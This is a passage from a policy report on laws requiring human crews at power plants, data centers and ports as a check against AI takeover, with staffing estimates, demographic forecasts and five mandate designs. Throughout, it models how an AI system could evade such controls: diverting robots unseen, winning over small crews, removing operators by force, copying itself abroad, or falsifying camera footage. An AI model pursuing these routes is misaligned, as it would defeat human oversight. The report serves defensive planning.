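**Extra delay = doubling time × log₂(larger number of robots ÷ smaller number)**

If the number of robots doubles every year, a mandate whose workers take ten times as many robots to replace lasts only 3.3 years longer. Replacing the 2 million workers in the table takes 400,000 robots, which is 4.6 doublings from the 16,000 made in 2025. A few years could still be very valuable if people used them to make AI systems safer, but employing millions of workers would be an expensive way to gain that time.

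Binder also considers what would happen if machines could not do some tasks. A mandate would have a similar effect by law. He thinks growth would continue for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. But engineering alone would not remove a legal barrier, so a mandate could last longer than the technical obstacles.

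Binder's more serious objection is that companies could build the automated economy somewhere else. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighboring state. If the United States and China both stopped, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting. He thinks some country would allow it, because the profits would be enormous and a two-year head start could quadruple production. An AI system could then leave the protected crews in place and get its electricity and chips from a country without them.

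### When refusing to work stops being enough

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least something without people. No major industry has reached this stage. If nobody could do any farm work, for example, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100 percent, as it would have in the year 1000. An industry reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing all the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left.

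Adequacy is the stage that matters most for a mandate. Until then, an AI system that lost every worker would lose all its production. Once machines reach adequacy, they could keep production going without people, though perhaps very badly, and that might be enough for an AI that only had to survive until it could build more robots. Crews could still stop a plant by locking its breakers, but their skills would no longer protect them from replacement.

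Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She expects it to reach parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes the chip factories and power plants, would follow. She expects AI systems to learn physical skills quickly by then, so the remaining delay would come mainly from deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to control.

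Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a human paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by deferring to their own computer on every move, but contributes nothing. Under a mandate, the operators' only contribution at that stage would be their power to refuse, and their employers would see their wages as pure cost. She thinks that armies would be entirely automated by the time AI production reached supremacy, and that AI systems could then easily take over the world. Two people in a control room could do little to prevent this if AI systems could send an army to remove them.

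### Whether anyone would notice

Supporters of a mandate can reply that replacing people with robots would take time and that the public would see the factories being built. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but Forethought expects that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

Robots have also spread more slowly than expected. Six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee visited the delivery-robot company Starship and wrote that its machines seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still have none of its robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all of a human body's abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra would watch trends in the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids factories make.

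These signs would be most useful for a large mandate. Anyone tracking deliveries would notice 400,000 robots going to substations and ports. The 2,000 robots in the first row of the table are only an eighth of the humanoids made in 2025, and an AI could divert them from warehouses without changing the production figures.

Probably nobody would notice when machines first became able to replace the workers. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand over AI research when machines could only just do it. The same is likely true of running a power plant. A government could check whether machines were capable by letting them run a few plants without people, but the test would also give the AI systems practice.

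Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that a very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Robot statistics would not include these machines. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some alternative to ordinary robots, but thinks the alternative could take decades to develop.

Even a clear warning may not change what people do. Hamlin writes that the FAA and the controllers' union spent at least two years openly preparing for their confrontation. Congress held hearings in early 1981 to try to prevent the strike, but both sides went ahead.

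## Whether shrinking populations would leave too few workers

Many rich countries will soon have fewer people of working age, but a mandate for human chokepoints would still require as many workers. Critics therefore expect a shortage of workers. Supporters answer that the AI that makes the mandate necessary will also put many people out of work.

### How fast workforces are shrinking

Most forecasts of future workforces start from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the world's population will probably peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. The number of people aged 25 to 64 will peak sooner, at just over 5 billion by 2072, according to PRB's *The Future of Work in 9 Charts*, which uses the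 same UN data.

So the world as a whole will not run short of workers for decades, and Africa will supply much of the growth. The decline is concentrated in richer countries. The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025* projected that the combined working-age population of its member countries, most of which are rich, would fall by 8 percent between 2023 and 2060. In more than a quarter of them, it would fall by over 30 percent.

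The United States is better placed than most countries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects that the country will age more slowly than others. But its working-age population has stopped growing, as the labor economist Gad Levanon points out (Levanon 2026, in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*), and immigration kept the labor supply rising through 2024.

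### What a smaller workforce does to the share

If the labor force shrinks by a fraction *d* and the mandate stays the same size, then

**New share = old share ÷ (1 − d)**

If the workforce fell by 30 percent, a mandate for a fixed number of workers that now takes 0.1 percent of them would take 0.14 percent, and one that now takes 25 percent would take 36 percent. Both shares would grow by the same proportion, but the large mandate would reduce the supply of workers for other jobs much more. Out of every 1,000 workers today, the small mandate leaves 999 for other jobs. After the fall it would leave 699, a drop of 30 percent, the same as with no mandate. The large mandate leaves 750 today and would leave 450, a drop of 40 percent. Hospitals, schools and builders would have to absorb the whole decline because the mandated crews could not legally shrink.

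A mandate requiring a quarter of all workers is far bigger than any of the earlier estimates. The largest of those, 10 million people at 500,000 sites, is 5.9 percent of the American labor force and would rise to 8.4 percent as the labor force shrank.

The formula assumes a fixed number of sites. That number depends on infrastructure, which does not shrink in proportion to population. A country that loses a fifth of its people does not close a fifth of its substations, because power lines to half-empty towns still need repairs. AI may also add sites, since new data centers need new power plants. If the number of sites doubled while the labor force fell by 30 percent, the small mandate would require 0.29 percent of workers and the large one 71 percent.

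### Japan's forecasts for 2040

The demographic objection should be strongest in Japan. In 2019 a labor ministry study group warned that the country's workforce could shrink by 20 percent between 2017 and 2040 if the economy did not grow and women and older people continued to have trouble finding work (The Japan Times, 2019).

The latest official forecast is much milder. Japan's economy ministry, METI, published it in June 2026 as *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）* (2026), a revised estimate of who will be doing which jobs in 2040. It projects that the number of people in work will fall 6 percent, from 67.06 million in 2022 to 63.03 million in 2040. The ministry also assumes that the working-age population will fall by 1 percent a year, or nearly 17 percent over the same period. It must therefore expect a larger share of working-age people to have jobs, or more people to work past the usual age.

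A mandate for 10,000 workers would take 0.015 percent of Japan's workforce in 2022 and 0.016 percent in 2040. A mandate for 2 million workers, the earlier figure for crews of four at 100,000 sites, would take 3.0 percent in 2022 and 3.2 percent in 2040. On these figures, the shrinking workforce barely increases the burden of either mandate.

The trouble is in the composition of the workforce. METI expects no large overall shortage in 2040, but it does expect people to have the wrong skills for the available jobs:

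| Type of work in Japan, 2040 | Workers needed | Workers available | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 10.39 million | 14.76 million | +4.37 million |
| On-site work, such as factory, construction and service jobs | 32.83 million | 30.23 million | −2.60 million |
| Professional and technical work | 18.67 million | 16.86 million | −1.81 million |
| Part of the professional group: people who put AI and robots to use | 7.82 million | 4.43 million | −3.39 million |

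This forecast also depends on heavy investment at home and on AI, robots and better-trained staff doing the work of about 2 million people. A mandate for 2 million human workers could cancel that entire saving if robots would otherwise have taken all of those jobs, while a mandate for 10,000 would cancel half a percent of it.

Other forecasters disagree about whether Japan will be short of people. Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026), who work for the consultancy Nomura Research Institute, expect a shortage of about 11 million workers in 2040 in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*. A forecaster interviewed in the education magazine リクルート カレッジマネジメント (2026) says that a 2023 estimate showed a shortage but left out AI agents and robots, and that a newer one that includes them shows a general surplus of people by 2040.

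The economist Takuya Hoshino of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute calculated both kinds of future with one model. Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (the title asks whose jobs AI will take), scored occupations on how easily software could replace them, and separately on how easily robots could. The scores came from a government database describing about 500 jobs. He then assumed that software would eventually replace 25 percent of the average worker's labor and robots another 15 percent, with both fully adopted by 2050. These are the resulting balances for the whole country, in millions of workers compared with 2025:

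| Scenario | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −1.8 | −8.1 | −15.7 |
| Software AI only | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Software AI and robots | +1.7 | +7.5 | +13.4 |

By 2050 the gap between the first and last scenarios is 29 million workers, more than fourteen times the 2-million mandate. Hoshino assumed the replacement rates, choosing them to fit earlier studies, and left out any new jobs that AI might create. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that Japan's labor supply depends far more on how much work AI takes over than on any mandate for a few million people.

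### Shortages that a national total hides

The best version of the demographic objection is that surplus clerks in Tokyo can't staff a substation in Hokkaido, and Japanese forecasts support it. METI expects greater Tokyo to have 1.93 million more workers than it needs in 2040, while Hokkaido is short 410,000 and the Tohoku region 530,000. Power plants, ports and long transmission lines need workers in regions like Hokkaido and Tohoku.

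A country with enough workers overall can still have too few in some occupations. In Hoshino's scenario with software AI alone, Japan has a net surplus of 2.7 million workers in 2050, with a surplus of 8.2 million in some occupations and a shortage of 5.5 million in others. Office workers make up about half of the surplus. The shortage includes 300,000 drivers and 90,000 electrical workers. METI also expects a shortage of 910,000 graduates from industrial high schools, where many technicians start.

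Small licensed occupations can run short of workers even when workers in general are plentiful. A reactor that must have ten licensed operators cannot fill a vacancy with an unlicensed office worker. A power company that loses its senior staff to retirement may wait years for qualified replacements, as the FAA did after the controllers' strike.

Still, the size of the mandate matters here too. Suppose Hokkaido had 100 protected sites with 20 workers each. Those 2,000 jobs would add about half a percent to the region's expected shortage, and employers could probably fill them by raising pay. With 5,000 sites of the same size, the mandate would require 100,000 workers and increase the shortage by a quarter.

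Ageing also gives companies a stronger reason to automate, so the countries with the fewest workers to spare would find a mandate hardest to keep. The main evidence is *Demographics and Automation* (2022), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that ageing leaves industry short of middle-aged workers, who do most of its manual production work, and that companies respond by installing machines.

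To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries' adoption of industrial robots from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s with the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots, and ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in adoption between countries. This comparison could mislead if, for example, a booming robot industry attracted young migrants, so they also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which later robot prices could not have affected. Countries predicted to age faster still adopted more robots. Within the United States, they found more companies that install robots in local areas that were ageing faster.

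The robots in the study were mostly machines bolted to factory floors, so it shows how companies respond to ageing in manufacturing but gives little evidence about power plants or ports. Other causes also account for about two-thirds of the variation. Still, it is clear enough that ageing pushes companies to automate, and that pressure would fall on the jobs a mandate covers, because they are among the easiest to automate. Among the 50 Japanese occupations that robots could most easily replace, Hoshino lists train drivers first, ships' engineers 18th, power station and substation operators 26th, and dockworkers 47th.

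### Workers that AI would free

The obvious weakness in the objection is that it counts every worker under the mandate as a loss to the rest of the economy. Many of them would be doing the same job without the law:

**Workers lost to other jobs = workers the mandate requires − workers employers would have kept anyway**

As long as robots cannot run a power plant, the plant needs at least as many workers as the mandate requires, so the mandate takes no one from other work. Once robots can run it, the mandate keeps workers there whom the plant no longer needs. But robots that can run a power plant can presumably also pack boxes and pick fruit, so at about the same time the people who used to do those jobs become available and labor gets cheaper.

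METI considers operating and inspecting equipment fairly easy to automate, and finding and repairing faults much harder. If METI is right, a law reserving repairs for people would cover many workers but draw almost none from other jobs for years, because people would be doing the repairs anyway. A law reserving control-room work for people would start drawing workers from other jobs sooner, but only a few thousand.

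In Hoshino's figures for 2050, with both software and robots in use, some occupations would have 15.3 million workers too many, and the shortage in the rest would fall to 1.9 million. A mandate for 2 million people would use only a small part of the surplus. The remaining shortage would be mainly in work where one person looks after another. Japan would still lack 610,000 care workers in institutions, the same number as without robots, because Hoshino assumes that machines cannot take over physical and emotional care. This shortage is a strong argument against putting millions of people in control rooms, but 10,000 operators would equal less than 2 percent of the missing care workers.

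Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to reduce demand for office workers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, the research group where Levanon works, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US. Its main finding, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have reduced white-collar jobs mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off.

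The 700,000 lost jobs alone exceed the roughly 540,000 field workers in the earlier count without truck drivers. But the 1.5 million missing jobs are the gap between actual employment and a trend line, and many of the people who might have held those jobs are probably working elsewhere. The size of the gap also depends on the trend chosen. Levanon extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 in *Three Million Missing Jobs* (May 2026) and got a gap twice as large. The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

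*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by an AI forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a much larger displacement of workers. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses it in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and hold it for a time at the level of top human experts. Even so, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo calls the scenario a proposal, not a prediction. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

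If 8 percent of about 340 million Americans still had paid jobs, 27 million people would be employed. A mandate for 2 million workers would equal 7 percent of those jobs, but the burden would be lighter than that share suggests because more than 100 million former workers would be free to fill the positions. Comparing a mandate with the number of people employed makes sense when nearly everyone who wants a job has one, but here it should be compared with the number of people able to work.

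Rapid growth could undo this advantage. The economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. If the number of power plants did the same, 1,000 plants would become about a million in ten years, and keeping two people present at each plant at all times would require 10 million workers instead of 10,000. After three more years it would require 82 million, almost half of today's labor force. Companies would probably build bigger plants as well as more of them, so the real increase should be slower. But a mandate tied to the number of sites could eventually require more workers than there are, even if other employers need hardly any.

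In a world with 8 percent employment, machines could also do nearly everything the crews do. The crews would be easy to find, but it would be much harder to keep an AI system from replacing them by force.

### Whether office workers would take the jobs

Surplus workers help only if they can learn the work and want to do it. The workers AI has affected so far are young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked monthly employment using records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that hit a whole company. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations remained stable.

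This is fairly good news for a mandate. A 24-year-old who spends four years learning to run a power plant can work there for decades, while a 58-year-old accountant would retire soon after qualifying. But young people who never got an office job have no work experience, and the senior posts would still be empty for years.

Moving between occupations is hard for most people. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may need new ones over the next decade. Only one in seven, about 1.6 million people, could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. That figure is across all growing occupations, most of which have nothing to do with electricity or ports. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. McKinsey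 also expects the economy to create more jobs than automation removes, especially in health care, construction and management. If so, employers hiring to meet a mandate would have to compete with other employers for workers.

People's willingness to do manual work depends partly on its status. Hoshino writes that Japanese families still regard university followed by an office job as the normal career, and often see manual work as something people settle for. He suggests raising its status through better-known skills tests and stronger vocational schools, and points to Germany, where the master craftsman's certificate officially ranks with a bachelor's degree.

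Pay can also do a lot to attract applicants. After the 1981 strike, the FAA had far more applicants than it needed, but too few could pass its academy. I expect the same under a small mandate. Secure, well-paid jobs would attract enough applicants, and the difficulty would be in selecting and training them.

A citizens' dividend like the one in *AI 2040* would make wages less attractive. People who already have everything they need may not want to work night shifts at a remote substation where little happens. The state could offer more money or shorter hours, but shorter hours would require more workers for each post, about ten if they worked 20 hours a week instead of 40.

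### Minimum crews on merchant ships

Merchant shipping has operated under a staffing mandate for decades. International safety rules require the country where a ship is registered to set a minimum crew for it, and the owner may not legally send it to sea with fewer people. The mandate shows what happens when a law ties the size of a workforce to the number of sites.

The shipping industry's two main trade bodies, BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, count the world's seafarers every five years. Their *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026) finds that 2.57 million qualified seafarers are available for 85,148 ships. About one in every 1,500 of the world's workers is therefore a qualified seafarer. The report puts demand at about 30 seafarers per ship. The legal minimum is presumably well below this, because cruise ships, which need large crews to look after passengers, account for more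 than a fifth of the demand for ratings (crew below officer rank).

There are 56,890 more ratings than the fleet needs, but too few officers:

| Year | Officers needed | Officers available | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 790,500 | 774,000 | 16,500 (2.1%) |
| 2021 | 883,780 | 857,540 | 26,240 (3.0%) |
| 2026 | 1,088,080 | 1,048,980 | 39,100 (3.6%) |

The trade bodies changed their methods after 2015, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Between those years the shortage grew by half, even though recruitment for the mandated jobs was very successful. Marine Link's *Ship Officer Shortage on the Horizon* (2021) reported the same two bodies' 2021 forecast that the fleet would need 89,510 more officers by 2026. The industry found 191,000, more than twice as many, but demand rose by 204,000, partly because the fleet grew by 14 percent.

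So the shortage arose because there were more ships and more crew per ship, and it was not severe enough to stop the fleet from growing. Population decline in rich countries hardly mattered, since shipowners recruit all over the world. The Philippines, India, China, Russia and Indonesia supply more than half of all seafarers. Recruiting abroad is easy for ships because crews can fly to a port and live on board. A power plant in Hokkaido could hire abroad only if Japan admitted the workers and they were willing to settle there, and a government might not want foreigners to hold a veto over the country's electricity.

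Shipping companies also trained more people and kept them longer. There is now one officer cadet for every 3.8 qualified officers, compared with one for every 7.6 in 2015. In the five years to 2021, the industry cut annual officer turnover from 8 to 6 percent, according to BIMCO (2021). At shipping's cadet ratio, a mandate with 10,000 operators would need about 2,600 trainees, which would use up the whole 25 percent reserve in the earlier estimates and leave nothing for vacancies or emergencies. A mandate that was not growing could operate with fewer trainees.

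Recruiting new cadets does little to fill the most senior ranks. Fewer than 4 percent of management-level officers are 30 or younger. In 2021 BIMCO found a particular shortage of management-level officers with technical experience, and in 2026 companies still had the most difficulty hiring engineering and deck officers. A crew manager quoted by the logistics firm Kuehne+Nagel said the competition was for talent more than for recruits in general. The Japanese forecasts have the same pattern, with plenty of people overall but too few who can do the difficult jobs.

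Shipping's turnover rate gives a rough idea of how many recruits a mandate would need each year. At 6 percent, a workforce of 10,000 would lose 600 people a year. If 58 percent of trainees passed, as at the FAA's academy after the strike, about 1,000 would have to start training each year to replace them. A workforce of 2 million would lose 120,000 people a year, nearly twice the number of officers who leave the world fleet, and would need more than 200,000 new trainees.

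## Which designs of mandate need few workers and which need many

A government can do little to change how many 30-year-olds it will have in 2050, but it can decide how many workers a mandate needs. The designs below differ in headcount by a factor of about 4,000, while even in severe forecasts, a rich country loses about a third of its workforce.

### The choices that set the headcount

Legislators writing a mandate would have to decide:

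- which steps the law covers, since a country has far fewer grid control centers than substations
- which duty it requires, because approving and switching take few people, while repair takes people wherever equipment breaks
- whether workers must be on site, and at what hours
- whether one crew may serve several sites
- how many people must agree before anything happens
- how large a reserve to keep for training, vacancies and emergencies

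Some of these choices settle others. If the law requires people to turn a hard-wired switch, for example, they have to be on site.

Most ways of reducing staff also make the mandate less secure. Having one crew serve five sites cuts the staff to a fifth, but an AI system that wins over that crew gets all five sites. Putting a second person at each post doubles the staff but, by the earlier consent calculation, makes a refusal much more likely. The best way to reduce staff is therefore to choose a step with few sites and staff those sites well.

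### Five designs for the United States

The estimates in this table are original to this report. They use the staffing formula with a coverage factor of five, plus a 25 percent reserve where the law sets the number of people at each site. The numbers of sites are assumed round figures. The American labor force is 170.5 million now and would be 119.4 million after a 30 percent decline. For the United States, that decline is a stress test rather than a forecast, but some other rich countries may face one that large.

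| Design | Main assumption | Workers | Share of labor force now | Share after 30% decline | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval at grid control centers and large data centers | 500 sites, 2 people at each | 6,250 | 0.004% | 0.005% | AI systems that keep running in large data centers when people want them off |
| Licensed operators at every large power plant | 1,000 plants, 2 people at each | 12,500 | 0.007% | 0.010% | AI systems that keep drawing power, whichever building they are in |
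| Resident crews at every plant, port and depot | 100,000 sites, 4 people at each | 2.5 million | 1.5% | 2.1% | Robots taking over sites unseen, and ways around a single guarded step |
| Workforce able to run vital services by hand | Vital workers in a three-month emergency | 27 million | 16% | 23% | Vital services collapsing after people switch AI off |
| Ban on robots in chosen steps | Today's field workers, without truck drivers | 540,000 | 0.32% | 0.45% | Robots already being in place when a takeover begins |

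### Two-person approval at control centers and data centers

The design that needs the fewest workers puts people where AI systems run. Suppose the country has 400 large data centers and 100 grid control centers, with two people always on duty at each. At a data center, both would have to turn a hard-wired switch once a day, or the building would lose power from the grid and from its own generators. At a control center, both would have to approve any command to reconnect a site that a crew had switched off.

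This takes 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 workers, or 6,250 with the reserve, which is about one American worker in 27,000. The demographic objection is weak here, even if the law also covers smaller buildings. With 5,000 data centers instead of 400, the total would be 63,750 workers, or 0.04 percent of the labor force. The data center crews could also stop AI systems without cutting power to hospitals, so they would have less reason to hesitate than power plant operators.

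With so few workers, the country would have no control over AI systems outside the listed buildings. An AI system could copy itself to smaller data centers or to another country. The approvals at control centers would also provide little protection by themselves, since the attackers in Ukraine sent their commands from the operators' own workstations. The breakers would have to reject any command sent without both people's physical keys.

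Pairs of workers driving from site to site could reduce the headcount further. If each pair turned the switches at four sites a day, 125 pairs could cover all 500. That makes 250 posts, each staffed eight hours a day, seven days a week. Such a post needs a third of the usual five workers, so the total would be about 420 people, or 520 with the reserve. But each site would be empty for most of the day, which would give a robot or a bribed electrician plenty of time to bypass the switch. In a country of this size, saving 5,700 workers is not worth that risk.

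### Licensed operators at every large power plant

Operators at power plants can stop AI systems in buildings that the law doesn't list, provided the law treats private generators as power plants. This design is the small mandate described earlier, which needs 12,500 workers including the reserve. The United States already employs about 34,500 power plant operators, so the demographic objection is weak here too. But shutting down the plants also cuts off homes and hospitals, and the design leaves repairs to robots.

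A bigger problem is that regulators set crew sizes for safety, and better technology lets them approve smaller crews. NuScale Power designed a plant with up to 12 small 50-megawatt reactors. The ordinary rule requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fueled reactor, so the plant would need up to 12 operators. In 2015 the company proposed six operators for all 12 reactors in a single control room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted six in its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023).

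By then the commission's staff had approved a crew of three, in a May 2021 evaluation included in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). A company using the certified design would still need an exemption to run the plant with three. The plan also drops the shift technical advisor, an engineer the commission had required on duty since the Three Mile Island accident.

NuScale Power tested the smaller crew in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room. The scenarios included accidents worse than the plant's design allows for and events affecting several reactors at once. Researchers measured how well the operators performed, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood what was happening. The commission's staff concluded that three people could handle the most demanding situations.

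With five rotations, a crew of three takes 15 operators, while a crew of 12 would take 60. If any operator can shut the reactors down, a crew of three is enough to stop all 12 reactors. But three people are easier to win over than 12. If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that everyone consents is 28 percent for 12 people and 73 percent for three. The simulator tests measured how well the crew coped with accidents, so their results don't apply to this risk.

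Newer rules allow smaller crews at other kinds of reactors too. Part 53, the licensing rules that let companies propose their own crews, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires a company to keep the crew in its approved staffing plan until it has permanently shut the reactor down and removed the fuel. A mandate could copy that provision to stop companies from cutting crews at will. But plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident may use operators who work under a general license instead of individual ones, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*.

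The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* goes further for microreactors, which are very small reactors that a factory could mass-produce. It would allow companies to run them remotely or let them run autonomously, and would replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The proposal implements a 2025 executive order and was apparently still pending in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

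These changes may be reasonable for safety, but a mandate can't simply use the safety regulator's crew sizes, because some plants could end up with nobody on site. A mandate that covers only large plants also needs to define "large" carefully. A threshold of 100 megawatts per reactor would exempt a 600-megawatt NuScale plant, because each of its reactors produces only 50. A data center could also avoid the threshold by buying its power from dozens of microreactors. Counting all the power a site or customer receives would prevent both. Requiring two people at each of 10,000 microreactors would still take only 125,000 workers, or 0.07 percent of the labor force.

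### Resident crews at every plant, port and depot

Keeping four people on duty day and night at each of 100,000 sites takes 2 million workers, or 2.5 million with the reserve. The crews would see robots arriving. An AI system that bypassed the power plant operators would still face people at the substations, ports and fuel depots.

Filling these jobs would be harder than their 1.5 percent national share makes it look, because most of them don't exist yet. Workers now drive out to many of these sites only when something breaks. Even if all roughly 540,000 field workers counted earlier joined the crews, employers would have about 2 million jobs left to fill. They would also have to start hiring at once, perhaps years before AI had freed many workers from other jobs. The small designs avoid this problem because they mostly keep people in jobs they already have.

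The demographic objection is therefore moderate for the country as a whole and strong in thinly populated regions, where there may not be enough people near the sites. Legislators could weaken the objection by requiring a resident crew only after an employer replaces its own workers with robots, so that the mandate would need workers at about the time robots made them available. But some robots would then be in place before the crews were, and sites that never had staff might remain unstaffed.

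The traveling crews described earlier, which visit five sites a week, would reduce the number of workers far more. Including the reserve, 100,000 sites would need roughly 125,000 people, a twentieth of the resident workforce and 0.07 percent of the labor force. The demographic objection would again be weak, but nobody would watch the sites between visits. Cameras might help, though an AI system that had broken into the network could alter the footage.

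### A workforce able to run vital services by hand

The other designs let people switch AI systems off, but do not ensure that people can manage without them. The table uses Mulhall and colleagues' estimate of 27 million vital workers, who would have today's machines and software. Running the same services by hand, or for longer than three months, could take more people.

If the law required all 27 million to work full time, they would make up 16 percent of today's labor force, and the demographic objection would be very strong. If the labor force shrank by 30 percent, their share would be 23 percent. At the top of Mulhall and colleagues' range, 48 million people would be 40 percent of that smaller labor force. No government would keep so many people in jobs that machines could do, except perhaps if almost nobody else had work.

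A mandate needs fewer workers if it requires only a basic level of service. Britain tried something similar for strikes with its Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023, which let employers name the workers who had to come in. The Department for Transport's *Minimum service levels for passenger rail* (2023) set the minimum at 40 percent of the timetable for strikes at train companies. For strikes by track and signaling staff, it listed priority routes that had to stay open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

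The rules differed because the two groups' workloads differ. Keeping a line open for 40 percent of its trains takes about as many track and signaling staff as keeping it open for all of them, so the Department for Transport treated each line as either open or closed. Limiting a line's hours, however, saved staff because it reduced the number of shifts. Adding routes took more and more staff for less and less benefit, since the busiest routes were already open. Train companies warned that running more than a certain share of the timetable would take nearly all their staff.

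A power grid has the same problem, because its lines and control rooms need people even when the grid carries little power. Suppose half of the 27 million vital workers were needed at any level of service, and the other half shrank in proportion to output. Cutting service by 60 percent would then reduce the workforce by only 30 percent, to 13.5 million + 0.4 × 13.5 million = 18.9 million people, or 11 percent of the labor force.

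The department also left train maintenance out of the rules, because companies had been able to reschedule it during short strikes. A workforce meant to run vital services for a few weeks could also leave out some maintenance, but one that had to last for years would need to include it.

These findings come from planning and consultation, not from experience with the law. Employers could choose whether to use the rules, and Local Government Lawyer's *Government to repeal Strikes Act 2023 including requirements on minimum service levels* reports that, according to the government that came to power in 2024, none had. NHS Employers' *Employment Rights Act 2025 now law* (2025) reports that the repeal took effect on December 18, 2025. The British law limited workers' power to stop a service, while a mandate against AI takeover depends on that power. A country with both kinds of law would have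 to exempt the protected crews from the limits on strikes. Otherwise, a government could order them to keep the data centers running.

Training people part time would save much more labor than lowering the level of service. If each of the 27 million people spent 12 of 245 working days a year on training and drills, this would take the time of about 1.3 million full-time workers, or 0.8 percent of the labor force. If the labor force shrank by 30 percent, the share would be 1.1 percent.

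American fire departments already rely on part-timers. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Fire Service Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 635,100 volunteers among the country's 1,018,100 firefighters, and 18,873 of the 29,452 departments are all-volunteer. Communities of fewer than 10,000 people typically depend on volunteers, and many remote substations and power lines are presumably near such places. Part-time work need not mean low standards, since many states require volunteers to meet a training standard that departments commonly use for paid firefighters.

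An ageing population affects part-timers too. The number of volunteer firefighters reached a low in 2023, and their average age is rising. The National Volunteer Fire Council attributes the difficulty in recruiting to heavier demands on volunteers' time, stricter training requirements and more two-income families. Volunteers also get more real practice than a reserve against AI takeover would, since fire departments' calls have more than tripled in 40 years. Reservists who only did drills would probably be slower and make more mistakes, so the country would be somewhat less prepared in return for the smaller burden.

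There is no evidence that a volunteer system could grow to 27 million people, more than 40 times the number of volunteer firefighters. Training and equipping a firefighter can cost more than $35,000. At that price, preparing 27 million reservists would cost about $945 billion, although electricians and water workers would need different equipment.

A reserve of 100,000 electrical workers would be more realistic. Training them for 12 days a year would take as much time as about 4,900 full-time workers put in, and setting up the reserve would cost $3.5 billion, at $35,000 per reservist. The demographic objection would be weak. The reservists could help power plant crews restore electricity to hospitals and waterworks after a shutdown, though they could not keep the whole country supplied. This help would make the crews more willing to order a shutdown. Legislators would need to be careful about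 who could call the reservists out, because a government could use them to replace crews who refused to restart a plant, much as the FAA replaced striking controllers in 1981 with supervisors, non-striking colleagues and military controllers.

### A ban on robots in chosen steps

A law can also reserve work for people without setting how many must be hired. For example, it could ban robots from repairing power lines, handling cargo, and maintaining railroads and pipelines. At today's productivity, this would cover the 540,000 field workers counted earlier. Cotra imagines a similar world, in which only people build and maintain power plants.

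CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety*, by Jennifer Sensiba, suggests keeping AI programs from controlling power generation, gas lines, water treatment plants and other critical facilities. Sensiba borrows from emergency management the idea that a disaster happens only when a hazard reaches something vulnerable. She expects dangerous AI to become harder to detect as computers shrink, so protecting vulnerable facilities should help even if someone builds such a system. She also suggests limiting the resources an AI program may legally control and denying it access to weapons, explosives and dangerous chemicals.

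Inspectors already visit most critical facilities, so Sensiba thinks detecting unlawful AI there would take little extra effort. This seems optimistic for software, because an inspector who would notice a robot in a substation might not recognize an AI program among a power company's other control software.

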